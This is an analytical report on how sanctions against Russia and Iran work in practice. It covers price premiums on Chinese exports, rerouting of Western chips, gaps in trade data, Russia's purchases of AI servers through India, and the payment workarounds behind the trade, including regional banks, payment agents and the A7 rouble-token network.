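Customs records seldom contain a price, so researchers divide the value of a shipment by its weight or the number of items to get a unit price. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, used other countries' export records to calculate unit prices for goods sold to Russia, then compared sanctioned products with other products before and after the invasion.

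The median price of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024. Press accounts agree on this figure and compare it with a rise of only 9%, but they disagree about which goods the 9% covers. Ma (2025), in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, applies it to sanctioned goods that Russia bought from other countries. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* applies it to similar goods that China sold to other customers.

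Ukrinform's reading, that Chinese sellers raised prices by 87% for Russia and 9% for everyone else, is more likely to be right. Ma also reports that Turkish prices for sanctioned goods rose by 25–55% compared with Turkey's other exports, and Simola writes that prices from Central Asia doubled. If both figures are correct, it is hard to see how other countries' prices could have risen by only 9%. If Ukrinform is right, a general rise in Chinese costs probably explains little of the increase for Russia.

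According to RBC-Ukraine, these figures cover machinery and mechanical appliances. That customs chapter includes computers and bearings, but integrated circuits are in a different chapter, so the 87% figure is weak evidence about microcontroller prices.

Ball bearings show why prices matter for judging quantities. The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024, which on its own suggests that Russia was getting many more of them. But the quantity fell by 13%. The change in unit price is

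1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02,

so each bearing cost about twice as much. For tapered roller bearings, the price nearly quadrupled.

A higher unit price may also mean that Russia was buying better bearings. Suppose that in 2021 it bought 90 ordinary bearings at $1 each and 10 precision bearings at $10 each, for an average of $1.90. A few years later, it has lost its German supplier and buys 70 ordinary and 30 precision bearings from China at the same prices. The average is now $3.70, or 95% more. Simola cites Russian surveys in which companies often rate substitutes, especially Chinese ones, below the goods they replaced, so better quality probably doesn't explain all of the actual increase. But a Chinese precision bearing could be worse than a German one and still cost far more than the average Chinese bearing.

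The July tracker instead measures the price premium Russia pays at a given moment. Risinger and colleagues divide the price Russia pays for each CHP product by the price other buyers pay, and cap extreme prices so that a few misreported shipments do not dominate the average. A premium of 100% means Russia pays twice as much as other buyers.

The premium Russia paid on Chinese goods reached about 300% in 2025, meaning it paid four times as much as China's other customers. Compared with world prices, the premium it paid across all its suppliers was below 50% for most of the war. Both figures can be correct even though China is the main supplier, because they use different benchmarks. Suppose China sells a part to most customers for $10 and to Russia for $40, while the average world price, including expensive German and Japanese versions, is $30. Russia then pays 300% more than China's other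 customers and 33% more than the world price.

For a Russian factory that used to buy from Germany, the lower figure may be closer to the real increase in cost. Chips also carried some of the smallest premiums. Tiers 1 and 2 had the lowest premiums on purchases from China, and Russia bought tier 2 goods from its other suppliers at a discount. The premium on machine tools from China was much higher, at nearly 300% in 2025, because Russia had few other sellers.

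### Did the threat to banks raise prices?

In November 2025 Hilgenstock wrote that the executive order had "likely driven up the price dramatically" by making banks more hesitant. Eight months later the tracker, which Hilgenstock co-wrote, found no immediate rise in the premium on Chinese goods after December 2023, whether compared with what China's other customers paid or with world prices.

The later finding deserves more weight because it rests on price data, while the earlier one rests on press reports about banks. It also fits the longer record. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia's import prices rose 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. The premium on Chinese goods doubled in 2023, when Russia began buying much more from China. Chinese sellers were therefore already charging Russia more before its payments became a serious problem.

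The order could still have raised Russian buyers' costs without changing the recorded price, because customs records contain the declared price of the goods and normally leave out payment fees. STT Logistics thought these fees could reach 15–20%.

A moderate price increase would also be easy to miss, because prices vary a lot from month to month. If Russia was already paying three times the normal price, a further 20% increase would raise that to 3.6 times. A threat of secondary sanctions that stopped shipments altogether would show up first in quantities, as it may have done in India.

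The premium did rise after the order and peaked at about 300%, more than a year later. Nervous banks may have contributed by leaving Russian buyers with fewer sellers to choose from. But China's share of the trade was also rising, which would have strengthened Chinese sellers' position even if every bank had cooperated. Risinger and colleagues make no claim about causes, and their data cannot separate the two effects.

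### Western parts or Chinese substitutes?

Threatening banks with sanctions can also affect trade in Chinese substitutes that export controls don't cover. The threat therefore adds more to those controls if most of Russia's supply is Chinese substitutes rather than rerouted Western goods. Estimates of the rerouted share differ widely across three studies.

Russian customs declarations record both where a product was made and where it was shipped from. Egorov and colleagues use this information to conclude that rerouting accounts for almost all of the increase in sales from friendly countries. About two thirds of the increase consisted of goods made in the sanctioning countries. Production in friendly countries contributed much less.

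Hilgenstock also used Russian customs records but looked only at CHP goods. Chinese substitutes made up most of Russia's imports of these goods in 2023. Goods made in sanctioning countries and resold through third countries made up only 14.2%, and another 24.9% came from Western companies' factories in third countries, such as an American firm's chip plant in Asia.

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026), which does not use Russian records, estimates that direct EU exports of high-priority goods to Russia fell by 93%. It also finds that countries that bought more of a product from the EU sold more of it to Russia, but only slightly more.

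| Study | Goods | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | All banned products, to December 2023 | Share of the increase from friendly countries that was made in sanctioning countries | About two thirds |
| Hilgenstock | CHP goods, 2023 | Share of all Russian imports that was made in sanctioning countries and resold | 14.2% |
| Ito | Goods under EU bans, 2019–2024 | Rise in a country's sales to Russia when its purchases from the EU rise by 1% | Mostly 0.02–0.03% |

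Part of the disagreement arises because a large share of the increase in imports is a much smaller share of all imports. If friendly countries' sales rise from 100 to 250, two thirds of the increase is 100, which is 40% of the new total. This rough calculation still leaves a gap between 40% and 14.2%. The choice of products may explain some of it, since China was already an important supplier of many CHP goods before the war.

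Ito's small numbers are least informative about chips. The study follows only goods that pass through the EU, so it misses chips shipped directly from Malaysia or Taiwan to Hong Kong. Risinger and colleagues also point out that China buys so much from the sanctioning countries for its own factories that resales to Russia would barely change its total imports from them. Ito found stronger links for high-priority goods in India (0.09%) and Turkey (0.08%), where this problem is less severe.

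The trackers also find little rerouting through Russia's partners in the Eurasian customs union, except in one category of computing hardware. Sales of switching and routing equipment to those countries rose after the invasion, and Sweden, the United States and Latvia account for most of the increase. Kazakhstan is the most common destination in cases of suspected rerouting. The Netherlands had been Russia's main supplier of this equipment, but its sales to the same countries show no such pattern.

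Most of the supply of CHP goods as a whole is probably Chinese. Processors seem to be an exception, because China never took over that trade and Hong Kong mainly resells chips made elsewhere. Risinger and colleagues think that Western products may still make up most of the processors and other circuits reaching Russia. Both export controls and the threat to banks apply to trade in those Western products, so Russia's purchases of Chinese power converters are a clearer test of what the threat to banks can do on its own.

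### What the records leave out

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022. For a time, researchers could still get records of individual shipments through unofficial channels, but those records are incomplete after 2023, so studies of later years rely on the export records of Russia's trading partners, known as mirror statistics. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024) uses them for the same reason.

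The timing of the change makes it harder to judge the effect of the threat to banks. Researchers can check trading partners' figures against Russian ones up to December 2023, but for the period after the order they mostly have to rely on the sellers' figures.

Some countries that sell to Russia, such as the United Arab Emirates, publish no product-level trade statistics, although about 5% of Russia's CHP imports came from the Emirates in 2023. When Chinese banks began turning importers away in 2024, some importers started paying through the Emirates. If the trade moved there too, it would appear in the statistics as a fall in Russian imports. In the April tracker, Kazakhstan's figures stopped in February 2024 and Thailand's in February 2025, right after its record month.

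Risinger and colleagues estimate that the countries with available data supply 97–98% of Russia's imports. But that share covers all imports, not just electronics, and investigators have linked the missing countries to evasion. Even the countries that do report appear to leave out a meaningful amount of trade. When the researchers compared trading partners' figures with Russian shipment records, China and Hong Kong were two important sources of the difference.

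The threat to banks also gives sellers a reason to hide their Russian customers. A Hong Kong dealer can name a buyer in Kyrgyzstan on the export declaration, or choose a customs code that no government has restricted. Simola notes that customs officers find it very hard to verify such codes. Recorded sales to Russia would then fall even if the same components arrived by another route.

These gaps probably make the threat look more effective than it was. The 2022 collapse is well established because it appears in Russian records, partners' records and the accounts of Russian companies. A fall after 2023 that appears only in the exporting country's statistics, as India's does, is less certain.

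### Chips made in 2026

Wreckage provides evidence that does not depend on customs declarations. On 12 August 2026, Ukrainian forces brought down a Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian attack drone, over Kyiv Oblast. Yurchenko (2026) reports in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* that Ukrainian military intelligence counted nearly 100 foreign components in the drone.

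Manufacturers stamp some chips with a date code, such as 2607 for the seventh week of 2026. Twelve of the drone's components had such codes: seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. Several timing chips had markings consistent with the American company CTS and dated from January, February and March 2026. A power diode attributed to Vishay, another American company, was from mid-February. The drone fell at most about seven months after the 2026 parts were made, and about five months after the newest chips were made. In that time the parts had to reach a Russian factory, and workers had to build them into the drone.

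All twelve dated components were made after Executive Order 14114, so they were bought while the threat to banks was in force and did not come from stocks Russia had built up earlier. This does not show that a bank knowingly accepted a Russian payment for American chips. Such parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries, says Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions policy, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). Only the last intermediary needs to receive money from Russia.

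The drone also contained a microcontroller attributed to STMicroelectronics, a European company. Its markings show that it was assembled and tested in Malaysia. If it went from there to a dealer in Hong Kong, no European customs office would have recorded it, so a study of EU exports would miss it.

Other weapons suggest that Russia still prefers Western chips for its newest designs. Mukhina's *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* (2026) reports that American companies made 52 of the 93 foreign parts in a new Russian cruise missile. Militarnyi's *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026) reports that American companies made more than three quarters of the components in the Geran-4's onboard computer. In the older Geran-2, by contrast, Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics by May 2026. Russian engineers may be able to switch to Chinese parts once a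 design has been in production for a while.

Ukraine has an interest in publicising these finds, but the date codes are specific enough for the manufacturers to check. Vishay and STMicroelectronics responded to the journalists without explaining how the parts reached Russia, and CTS did not respond. Banks are only one possible point of failure. The United States has also enforced the export controls lightly, imposing six corporate penalties since January 2025 over exports to Russia, worth $5.6 million in total.

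A high price may matter little for hardware like this drone. If its 100 or so foreign parts normally cost $5 each, a 300% premium on all of them would add $1,500 to its cost. One drone cannot show how many such chips Russia gets, or how many more it would have bought without the controls and the threat to banks.

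## Have Russia and Iran been kept from AI processors?

Russia has obtained thousands of AI processors since the United States began threatening foreign banks with sanctions, but leading American developers use hundreds of thousands. In the largest well-documented purchase, Russia bought servers containing nearly 9,000 processors through India between April and August 2024. Russia's largest bank has since looked for chips in China, where domestic buyers compete for all that factories can make. American prosecutors have described Iranian purchases of networking equipment and unspecified computer processors, but public cases offer little evidence about AI processors.

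### The servers from Mumbai

Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in northern Mumbai, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024) traced the sales through data from two trade-tracking firms. The Edge Malaysia, which republished the investigation, puts their value at $300 million. Each server holds eight AI processors made by Nvidia or AMD. Specifications were available for 998 of the servers, all of which had Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training large models.

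At least 834 of the servers were recorded as originating in Malaysia, and India imported 1,407 of the same model from Malaysia between March and August. According to the shipping documents, a Dell subsidiary in India ordered the imports and the Singapore branch of another Dell subsidiary supplied them. It is unclear how the machines then got from Dell's subsidiary to a drug company. Dell said it had stopped selling to Russia in February 2022 and required its resellers to follow export controls. Shreya broke no Indian law, because India has not joined the sanctions.

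Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, imported the servers. Main Chain had existed only since January 2023, and its director had previously run a travel agency and a tour operator. Shreya had earlier sold computer hardware to another Russian trader, Lanprint, which resold equipment to a company called Silkway. Shreya stopped dealing with Lanprint and Silkway two months before the United States sanctioned them.

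The final users are unknown. The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk* names Main Chain among Russian importers of computer hardware and finds that larger companies often end up with server parts that small resellers nominally import.

The number of processors is easier to establish:

1,111 servers × 8 = 8,888 processors, including 998 × 8 = 7,984 confirmed H100s.

If one Russian company had installed all 8,888 processors in one place, it could have done as much computing in about two weeks as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million processor-hours on a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

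But the Indian shipments are small by the standards of the leading American companies. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, roughly eleven times as many. The largest sites of 2026 are closer to the equivalent of a million H100s, so the Indian shipments would be less than 1% of one site. They are also small compared with the smuggling to China, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

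The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya on 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg published its investigation, along with a Russian importer it called Mein Chein, apparently Main Chain. The Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) put Shreya's shipments since 2023 at only "tens of millions of dollars". At an average price of about $260,000 per server, even $99 million would have bought only 380 servers, with about 3,000 processors. Bloomberg's higher figure is more likely to be right because it rests on a count of individual machines. In June and August alone, India also recorded $206 million in sales to Russia in the customs tier that includes servers.

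Servers sold by Shreya, a drug company, probably accounted for a large part of the Indian trade that collapsed in September 2024. The $7 million that India sold in the whole tier that month would have paid for about 27 such servers. The collapse therefore looks more like the end of one very large line of business than like many Indian component exporters losing their banks at once.

The collapse came before Bloomberg's investigation and the sanctions on Shreya, so neither can have caused it. Shreya's bank may have become nervous after the American warnings that summer, but the company may also have lost its supplier or filled its orders. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence that the threat to banks worked than it appears from the monthly totals alone.

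### The missing bank

Executive Order 14114 had been in force for more than three months when the surge in server sales began. Neither Bloomberg nor the Treasury named a bank that handled the payments. In the same October action, the Treasury sanctioned a Hong Kong company, Polar Bear Electronics, as a financial intermediary for another supplier. It was therefore looking at payment channels, but its entry for Shreya doesn't mention any.

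Rupees are one plausible means of payment. Russia had accumulated a large stock of them by selling oil to India, and officials cited by Fortune (2024) said this was a key reason Russia bought technology there. As with yuan payments, no American bank would need to take part, but the Indian bank would risk losing its dollar accounts.

Shreya also had an unusual tie to a Russian bank. In the 2022–23 financial year it owed 7.6 billion rupees, 85% of it to Promsvyazbank, the sanctioned defence lender that later worked with Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan. In principle, the Russian importers could have paid Promsvyazbank in Moscow, which could then have reduced Shreya's debt without sending any money to India. There is no evidence that they did. That debt was about $78 million, so cancelling all of it would have covered only about a quarter of the $300 million, and Shreya also had to pay whoever supplied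 the servers.

The change in Shreya's business would have been hard for an Indian bank to miss. From January 2022 to August 2024, the company sold Russia $22 million worth of medicine. In the last five months of that period, it also sold Russia servers worth almost 14 times as much. OFAC advises banks to look for this kind of mismatch between a customer's history and its payments. But a bank that only checked names against the American sanctions list would not have found Shreya or Main Chain.

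Since the October listing, any foreign bank handling a significant payment for Shreya has faced an explicit risk of secondary sanctions under the executive order. Shreya's entry in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, still there in December 2025, refers to these sanctions. The known servers had reached Russia before the listing.

### Blocked payments before the order

Banks had refused payments for servers even before the order. Ukrinform's *Kazakhstan, Armenia, Hong Kong blocking payments from Russia over "parallel imports"* summarises a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that banks in the three places had begun in the previous two weeks to block payments from Russian companies for servers, processors, microcircuits and telecoms equipment. The refusals appear to date from around June 2023, because the EU was still discussing a mechanism against countries that helped Russia evade sanctions,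 which it adopted that month.

The order came about six months later, so it cannot explain these refusals. Kommersant's sources thought the banks feared secondary sanctions for dealing with sanctioned Russians, a risk that already existed under earlier American rules. Foreign banks had begun to check Russian payments by hand. Suppliers responded by looking for other ways to pay and declaring the goods under different customs codes. Some expected to buy complete machines instead of components.

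Georgy Vlastopulo, head of the Russian logistics company Optimalog, predicted a shortage of sanctioned products within six months to a year. Less than a year later, Shreya's server sales surged. Russia imported 35,000 servers of all kinds in 2024, according to figures from the Russian outlet RBC cited by The Insider. The refusals did not stop the trade, though some buyers may well have gone without.

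### Sberbank looks to China

Before the war, Sberbank and the Russian internet company Yandex built their large AI machines with Nvidia chips. Three of Yandex's machines and two of Sberbank's were on the November 2021 list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. In 2023 German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, told Russian lawmakers that graphics cards for high-performance computing were probably its most critical hardware dependency. Marrow reports in *Russia's Sberbank CEO names graphics cards as trickiest hardware to replace* that Gref hoped Chinese production would solve the problem in time.

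Three years later, on 20 May 2026, during President Putin's visit to Beijing, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (Bryanski, 2026) quoted Gref as still hoping to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, the bank's flagship model. He did not say which chips. The most likely candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950 family, the most advanced in China, though Bryanski notes that it still trails Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100.

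Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* explains why these chips are hard to get. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 units of one version, the 950PR, in 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had already ordered $5.6 billion worth, and Alibaba and Tencent were competing for the rest. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes the processors, gets a low share of working chips from each wafer. Production takes about eight months, so an order for Sberbank started on the day Gref spoke would not have been finished before January 2027.

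Sberbank would also need more than one kind of chip. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for running trained models, especially the stage that processes a user's prompt. Huawei did not expect to ship the 950DT, its version for training, until the last quarter of 2026.

The published figures also give a rough minimum price. If ByteDance's order were for 2026 production, it could not exceed 750,000 chips, so each would cost at least

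$5.6 billion ÷ 750,000 ≈ $7,500.

Matching the 8,888 processors that came through India would cost Sberbank at least $66 million. The cost would probably be far higher, because ByteDance cannot have bought Huawei's entire output.

Russian factories cannot yet replace foreign AI processors. In January 2026 Sberbank bought 41.9% of Element, the country's largest electronics producer, for 27 billion roubles ($356 million). Element mainly serves defence and industrial customers. Russia aims to make chips with 65-nanometre features by 2030, when that technology will be about 25 years old. Tom's Hardware reports that Sberbank relies mostly on Western processors it had stockpiled and some Chinese alternatives.

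In September 2026 Gref estimated that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and blamed limited computing capacity. According to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*, he said that success now depended on running many experiments in parallel. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, replied that enlarging models brings limited gains and that how people use them matters more. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) adds that Gref thought Chinese companies had no shortage of capacity. The competition for Ascend chips suggests that they do have a shortage, though they certainly have far more capacity than Sberbank.

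Gref gave no number of processors, and a six-month lag is a poor basis for estimating one. Adapting a freely available Chinese model takes much less computing power than training a new one, so Russian products could stay close to Chinese ones even if the hardware gap grew. Many Russian companies do adapt Chinese models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). Industry leaders quoted there in September 2025 also put the lag at six months, but behind global competitors. Yandex's comments in the article cover its products, not its computing capacity.

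A few newer Western chips appear to have reached Russia since the Indian sales. In February 2026 the Russian server maker Yadro announced support for Nvidia's H200 and for a workstation-class chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. www1.ru (2026) reports that Yadro tested servers with up to four H200s. Testing requires only a few processors, so the tests are evidence that Yadro had access to samples, but they don't show how many it can sell.

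### Iran

The American cases involving Iran mostly concern less advanced equipment. In July 2025 federal authorities arrested Bahram Ostovari, an Iranian national accused of using two front companies in the United Arab Emirates to send railway signalling and telecoms systems to Tehran. *Iranian National Charged in Plot to Subvert US Sanctions Against Islamic Republic* (Pierre, 2025) reports that the goods included "sophisticated computer processors", a description that could apply to industrial controllers as well as to AI chips such as the H100.

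The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Jamshid Ghomi, a technology executive arrested in June 2026, bought networking equipment for more than a decade. According to Iran Watch's summary of the case, *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge* (2026), he made more than 400 of these purchases through eBay and PayPal from 2011 to 2015 and sent the goods to intermediaries in the Emirates. PayPal is an American company that already had to obey primary sanctions, so a threat to third-country banks would have made no difference to those purchases.

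One seizure may involve Iran, but the evidence is weak. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the seizure of more than $50 million of advanced graphics processors in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The department said the chips were "destined for China and other restricted locations" (quoted in Axios, *DOJ*, 2025), but did not specify the other locations. The defendants allegedly worked with a Chinese AI company. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), a survey of American cases, describes several schemes to send AI processors to China but none involving Iran.

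A lack of prosecutions does not prove that Iran has no such chips. The evidence about Shreya's servers came from trade data, and an Iranian purchase through a country where the sale was legal could escape American courts in the same way. Iran could probably have afforded a large purchase. A thousand servers at Shreya's price would have cost $260 million, about 3% of the $9 billion that Iran's front companies moved through American correspondent accounts in 2024. There is no good public evidence for or against a purchase of that size.

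### Four causes of scarcity

Export controls and the departure of Western suppliers both began to limit Russia's access in early 2022, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed. Dell left Russia in the same month that the United States imposed its wartime controls. The controls would now stop Dell from returning, but it might still refuse Russian customers if Washington lifted them. The Indian route bypassed both obstacles, so it does not show which was greater.

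Chinese demand is easier to identify as a separate cause. Dell's withdrawal doesn't affect what Huawei sells, and even ByteDance, which can pay in yuan through any Chinese bank, has to compete for Ascend chips, so a buyer with no sanctions problem would also have to wait. But American controls contribute to the shortage by keeping the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, which leaves SMIC to make Ascend processors with older ones. Sberbank's difficulty in buying Chinese chips is therefore partly an effect of export controls aimed at China.

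Payment is the main obstacle when a buyer has found a willing seller but a bank blocks the transfer. Kommersant's sources described this happening with ordinary servers in 2023. There is no similar account for AI processors from either Russia or Iran, and the one large Russian purchase apparently went through despite the executive order. It is unclear whether banks helped end that trade in September 2024.

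A payment from Sberbank to Huawei would be a much clearer test. Any Chinese bank that handled a transfer of $66 million or more from Sberbank would risk secondary sanctions. Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's deputy, was already complaining about rejected payments in June 2026, although not about chips. As long as Huawei has no processors to spare, a bank may never have to decide whether to handle a payment from Sberbank for them.

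## How do restricted buyers pay when banks refuse?

Russian and Iranian buyers mostly pay through banks that do little dollar business, or through companies in other countries that are not on any sanctions list. These routes are slower and more expensive than an ordinary transfer, and there are no public figures for how much money each one handles in electronics payments. The largest known route, a Russian network called A7, claims to handle the equivalent of about 13% of Russia's foreign trade, but American investigators have traced far less.

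### Banks with little to lose

When large Chinese banks began refusing Russian payments in early 2024, some of the business moved to small regional banks, which had little dollar business to lose. *Russia dumping the dollar for the yuan is an imperfect sanctions fix* (Aris, 2024) cites the political economist Alexandra Prokopenko, who pointed out that China has more than 4,500 regional banks.

Payments through small banks with no American business took 18 days on average, and these banks said they lacked the staff to serve Russian clients. By September 2024, banks in China's border regions had filled only part of the gap, and OSW thought they did not have the resources or organisation to do more.

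By May 2024, small rural commercial banks in the Chinese cities of Shenzhen, Dongguan and Kunshan had also stopped taking Russian payments entirely. These cities are centres of export manufacturing, so the banks probably had many customers who needed dollars. OFAC could also block a willing bank, as it did with Keremet in Kyrgyzstan, or frighten the larger bank it settles through. But an importer who loses one regional bank can look for another.

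VTB's Shanghai branch offered another way to pay. If the importer and the supplier both had accounts there, the branch could move yuan between them on its own books without a Chinese bank's approval. In the spring of 2024 people queued to open accounts. But a supplier who wanted to spend the money elsewhere still needed a Chinese bank to accept a transfer from the branch. After the United States sanctioned the branch in June, Bank of China and others stopped dealing with it, which badly damaged a channel that many importers had only just started to use.

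### Companies that pay for someone else

A payment agent keeps the Russian buyer's name out of the transfer. The importer pays the agent in Russia, and a company abroad that works with the agent pays the supplier from its own account. The supplier's bank sees a customer in, for example, the Emirates. Before the December 2023 order, a payment typically involved one Russian bank and one foreign bank. By May 2024, according to Prokopenko, it could involve as many as five other banks.

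*‘There will be no trace’* (Peutherer, 2026) describes a year-long investigation in which reporters posed as businessmen with payments to hide. They contacted nine payment providers on the messaging service Telegram, and seven were eager to help. A representative of one, Adwin, said that 90% of its customers dealt in sanctioned goods, and mentioned chips and processors. He said Adwin could disguise payments through 30 companies, including one that builds villas in Indonesia. His sales pitch is weak evidence about the size of this trade, but it suggests that chip buyers are among the customers.

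Another provider, SCS Consulting, handles about $20 million on an average day, according to its owner, who also chairs an intergovernmental committee on cross-border payments. Over 250 working days, that would be $5 billion a year.

Agents charge a fee, and using one carries a risk of fraud. One online reviewer accused Adwin of stealing customers' money, but the company denied it. An importer would find it hard to sue over a payment that was meant to evade sanctions.

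Banks can interrupt this route if they ask why a villa builder is paying for microcontrollers, and governments can sanction the companies or prosecute the people behind them. In late 2024, police from four countries acted against a money-laundering network that spanned 30 countries and served Russian clients. Peutherer found that the networks were thriving again by 2026, though one provider, FinPlatform, closed shortly after the reporters approached it.

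Iran's shadow banking works in much the same way. Iranian banks set up companies to manage their foreign transactions, and these companies use exchange houses to form front companies abroad, according to Mondaq. FinCEN found that companies that were probably shells moved $5 billion in 2024. Most of it went to the Emirates from accounts that Hong Kong companies held at banks in China.

Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026) gives the main routes for the $14.7 billion in FinCEN's latest count. About $2.6 billion went from banks in mainland China to banks in the Emirates. The next two routes, from Singapore and the United Kingdom, carried just under $1 billion each. Together the three account for less than a third of the total, so closing the busiest route would leave most of the money moving. But all three end at banks in the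 Emirates, so those banks are a better place to intervene. Technology procurement was one of the industries involved, but FinCEN gave no separate amount for it.

### Offsetting debts, barter, gold and cash

Importers can avoid a cross-border payment if another Russian company has money in the supplier's country. Suppose a Russian timber exporter has $1 million worth of yuan in a Chinese account, and a Russian importer owes a Chinese supplier the same amount. The exporter pays the supplier in China, and the importer pays the exporter in roubles in Moscow. INSTEX was meant to offset Iranian trade in the same way. OSW describes platforms that connect Russian importers with exporters who hold "clean" yuan in China.

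The Russian government made this easier by letting exporters keep more of their foreign earnings abroad to pay for imports. It originally required them to bring home 80% of those earnings, but cut the requirement to 60% in June 2024 and 40% in October (Wiśniewska, 2025, *A Game of Cat and Mouse*).

Offsetting works only if trade in the two directions roughly balances. Russia's trade with India did not, and its oil sales there left about $40 billion in rupees stuck in Indian banks in 2023. The companies cleared most of it the next year, partly by investing in India and using other currencies. Russia has since had the opposite problem with China. By the end of 2025 it was spending more yuan than it earned, which left less to offset. The Chinese bank that holds the exporter's account can also refuse to pay a components dealer from it.

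Restricted buyers can barter without a bank, but each side must want what the other is selling. A chip dealer in Hong Kong, for example, is unlikely to want a shipload of wheat. OSW mentions only attempts to set up a barter system.

Gold is easier to sell. An estimated 20–25 tonnes left Russia outside official export channels in 2022, worth roughly $1.2–1.5 billion at that year's prices. Paying for a $1 million order would have taken about 17 kilograms. Wiśniewska thinks buyers in the Emirates, Turkey and China probably pay for some Russian gold in convertible currency, often in cash. Russia has since classified its gold statistics, so it is unclear how much gold now goes toward paying for imports. Customs officers can seize gold or cash at a border, and a supplier who accepts either may later have to explain it to a bank.

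### A7 and its rouble token

Promsvyazbank, the state-owned defence lender that worked with Keremet, created the payment agent A7 in late 2024 with Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman convicted of fraud. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) explains that A7 relies on "subagents", companies in third countries that use false trade documents to make payments for sanctioned parties look like ordinary commerce. According to Meduza, there are hundreds of these companies.

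A7 also created A7A5, a stablecoin (a crypto token whose price follows an ordinary currency) tied to the rouble. The token launched in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025 and is issued by Old Vector, a Kyrgyz company. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* adds that Grinex and Meer, two exchanges that trade the token, are also registered there. The Kyrgyz state bank that handles all the country's cross-border rouble transfers reportedly has links to Shor too.

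Grinex is the successor to Garantex, once one of Russia's largest crypto exchanges. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's main web domain and froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency. They could freeze most of it because it involved USDT, a dollar stablecoin whose issuer, Tether, is subject to some American oversight. Garantex moved its operations to Grinex, which had reportedly been in preparation for months, and transferred many of its assets using A7A5, a rouble token that is not subject to American oversight.

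Few foreign suppliers have much use for rouble tokens. RUSI's podcast *A7A5*, an interview with the founder of the crypto-tracing company Elliptic, describes the token as a bridge from roubles to USDT, which people can easily sell for dollars. This conversion needs an exchange with enough of both tokens, so sanctioning the exchanges may do more damage than sanctioning A7A5 itself.

Reports of A7's size differ mainly because they measure different things. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026) repeats the US Treasury's payment figures, while EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026) gives two totals for the token.

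| What it measures | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A7 transactions, by its own account | To January 2026 | 7.5 trillion roubles ($91.5 billion) | Newsroom America |
| Payments by subagents that FinCEN identified | January 2025–June 2026 | Over $17 billion | Newsroom America |
| A7A5 transactions, according to FinCEN | February 2025–June 2026 | At least $179.1 billion | EconoTimes |
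| A7A5 turnover, according to Promsvyazbank's chairman | To October 2026 | About $140 billion | EconoTimes |

The token figures are gross turnover and a poor measure of payments for goods. If an importer buys $1 million of tokens, moves them to an exchange and swaps them for USDT, the three steps could add $3 million to turnover for a single $1 million purchase. Traders who swap the tokens for profit add to the total without buying any goods.

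The $17 billion is probably the best guide to payments for goods, although it also includes Iranian money and other flows. That is about $11 billion a year, less than 2% of Russia's foreign trade. The true figure may be somewhere between FinCEN's and A7's, because FinCEN counts only what it can identify and A7 has a reason to exaggerate when advertising its service. A7 says it processes more than 2,000 transactions a day. If its total covers about a year, the average transaction would be around $125,000, a believable size for an order of components. Meduza's figure of 7.5 billion roubles for the first half of 2025 should probably be 7.5 trillion, since 7.5 billion roubles is only about $90 million.

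Governments have acted against the exchanges, the token and the companies in turn. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) covers the European measures.

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | United States, United Kingdom | Sanctions on Grinex and companies linked to A7A5. The US list includes A7 and Old Vector |
| October 2025 | European Union | Sanctions on the token and an exchange |
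| April 2026 | European Union | Ban covering the whole Russian crypto sector and the central bank's digital rouble |
| May 2026 | United Kingdom | Sanctions on more crypto networks that help finance Russia's war |
| July 2026 | European Union | Sanctions on two A7 companies, the head of A7A5 and a deputy chairman of Promsvyazbank. Ban on dealing with 14 crypto firms in third countries, three of them linked to A7 |
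| October 2026 | United States | A7 designated a "significant transnational criminal organization". FinCEN proposes to ban transfers involving subagents |

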